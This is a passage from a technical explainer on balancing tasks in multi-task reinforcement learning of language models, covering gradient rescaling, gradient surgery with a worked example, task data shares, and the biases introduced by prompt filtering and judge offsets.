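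Dividing each task's gradient by its length would remove the effects of score spread and of differences in the text, but it would also enlarge gradients that should be small. A task's gradient is mostly noise once the policy has mastered the task, or if the judge can't tell good responses from bad. The division would give this noise as much influence as another task's useful signal. The results of Wu and colleagues don't show that it would help either, since the tasks with small gradients often improved as much as the others or more.

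Gradient surgery corrects the directions of the gradients instead of their lengths. Cai and colleagues, who found conflicts between mathematics and chat, use a version of it that works on separate parts of the network. In the basic form, if the chat gradient g₂ points partly against the mathematics gradient g₁, the algorithm removes the opposing part:

new g₂ = g₂ − ( g₁ · g₂ / g₁ · g₁ ) · g₁

If the mathematics gradient is g₁ = (1, 0) and the chat gradient is g₂ = (−0.5, 1), gradient surgery removes the part of g₂ that opposes g₁. The new chat gradient is (0, 1), which no longer undoes progress in mathematics. But if the chat judge correctly penalises a habit that the mathematics verifier ignores, removing the opposing part could preserve that habit. Surgery also changes nothing when the gradients are at right angles, however unequal their lengths.

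Lin and colleagues turned a decline in code performance into an improvement by combining the updates from different tasks differently while keeping the same rewards, which is the clearest sign that such methods can matter. These methods can reduce interference between tasks, but they can't separate gradients based on accurate scores from those based on biased ones. Keeping a separate gradient for each task also takes more memory or computation.

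### How much each task should count

Even with equal advantages and equal gradients, a developer still has to decide how much of the training each task type gets. That decision depends on the developer's priorities, so no formula for the advantages can settle it. In *GoLongRL*, exact-match questions make up 34.4% of the data and summaries 0.5%. Rescaling gives a typical prompt of either type a similar influence, but there are about 66 times as many exact-match questions, so their total influence is about 66 times as large. That may be reasonable if users rarely ask for summaries.

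Some methods change these shares without the developer noticing. To save computation, many training runs discard prompts on which every response earns the same score. Ramesh and colleagues point out that this tilts the batches towards tasks with fewer such prompts and may lower average performance. Suppose a batch has equal numbers of programming and poetry prompts, and 80% of the programming prompts but only 20% of the poetry prompts get responses with different scores. Four fifths of the remaining prompts are then about programming. To restore an even split, the developer would need to sample four times as many poetry prompts as programming prompts.

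Ramesh and colleagues also note that maximising the average reward across tasks may not improve every task, since large gains on one can make up for none on another. A developer who wants balanced skills could give more weight to whichever task has the lowest average score. That works with verifiers if the developer is willing to compare success rates across tasks. With a judge, the lowest-scoring task may only be the one the judge marks most strictly. If the judge gives competent programs 8 and equally competent poems 6, this rule would keep shifting training towards poems because of an offset that GRPO would otherwise have cancelled.
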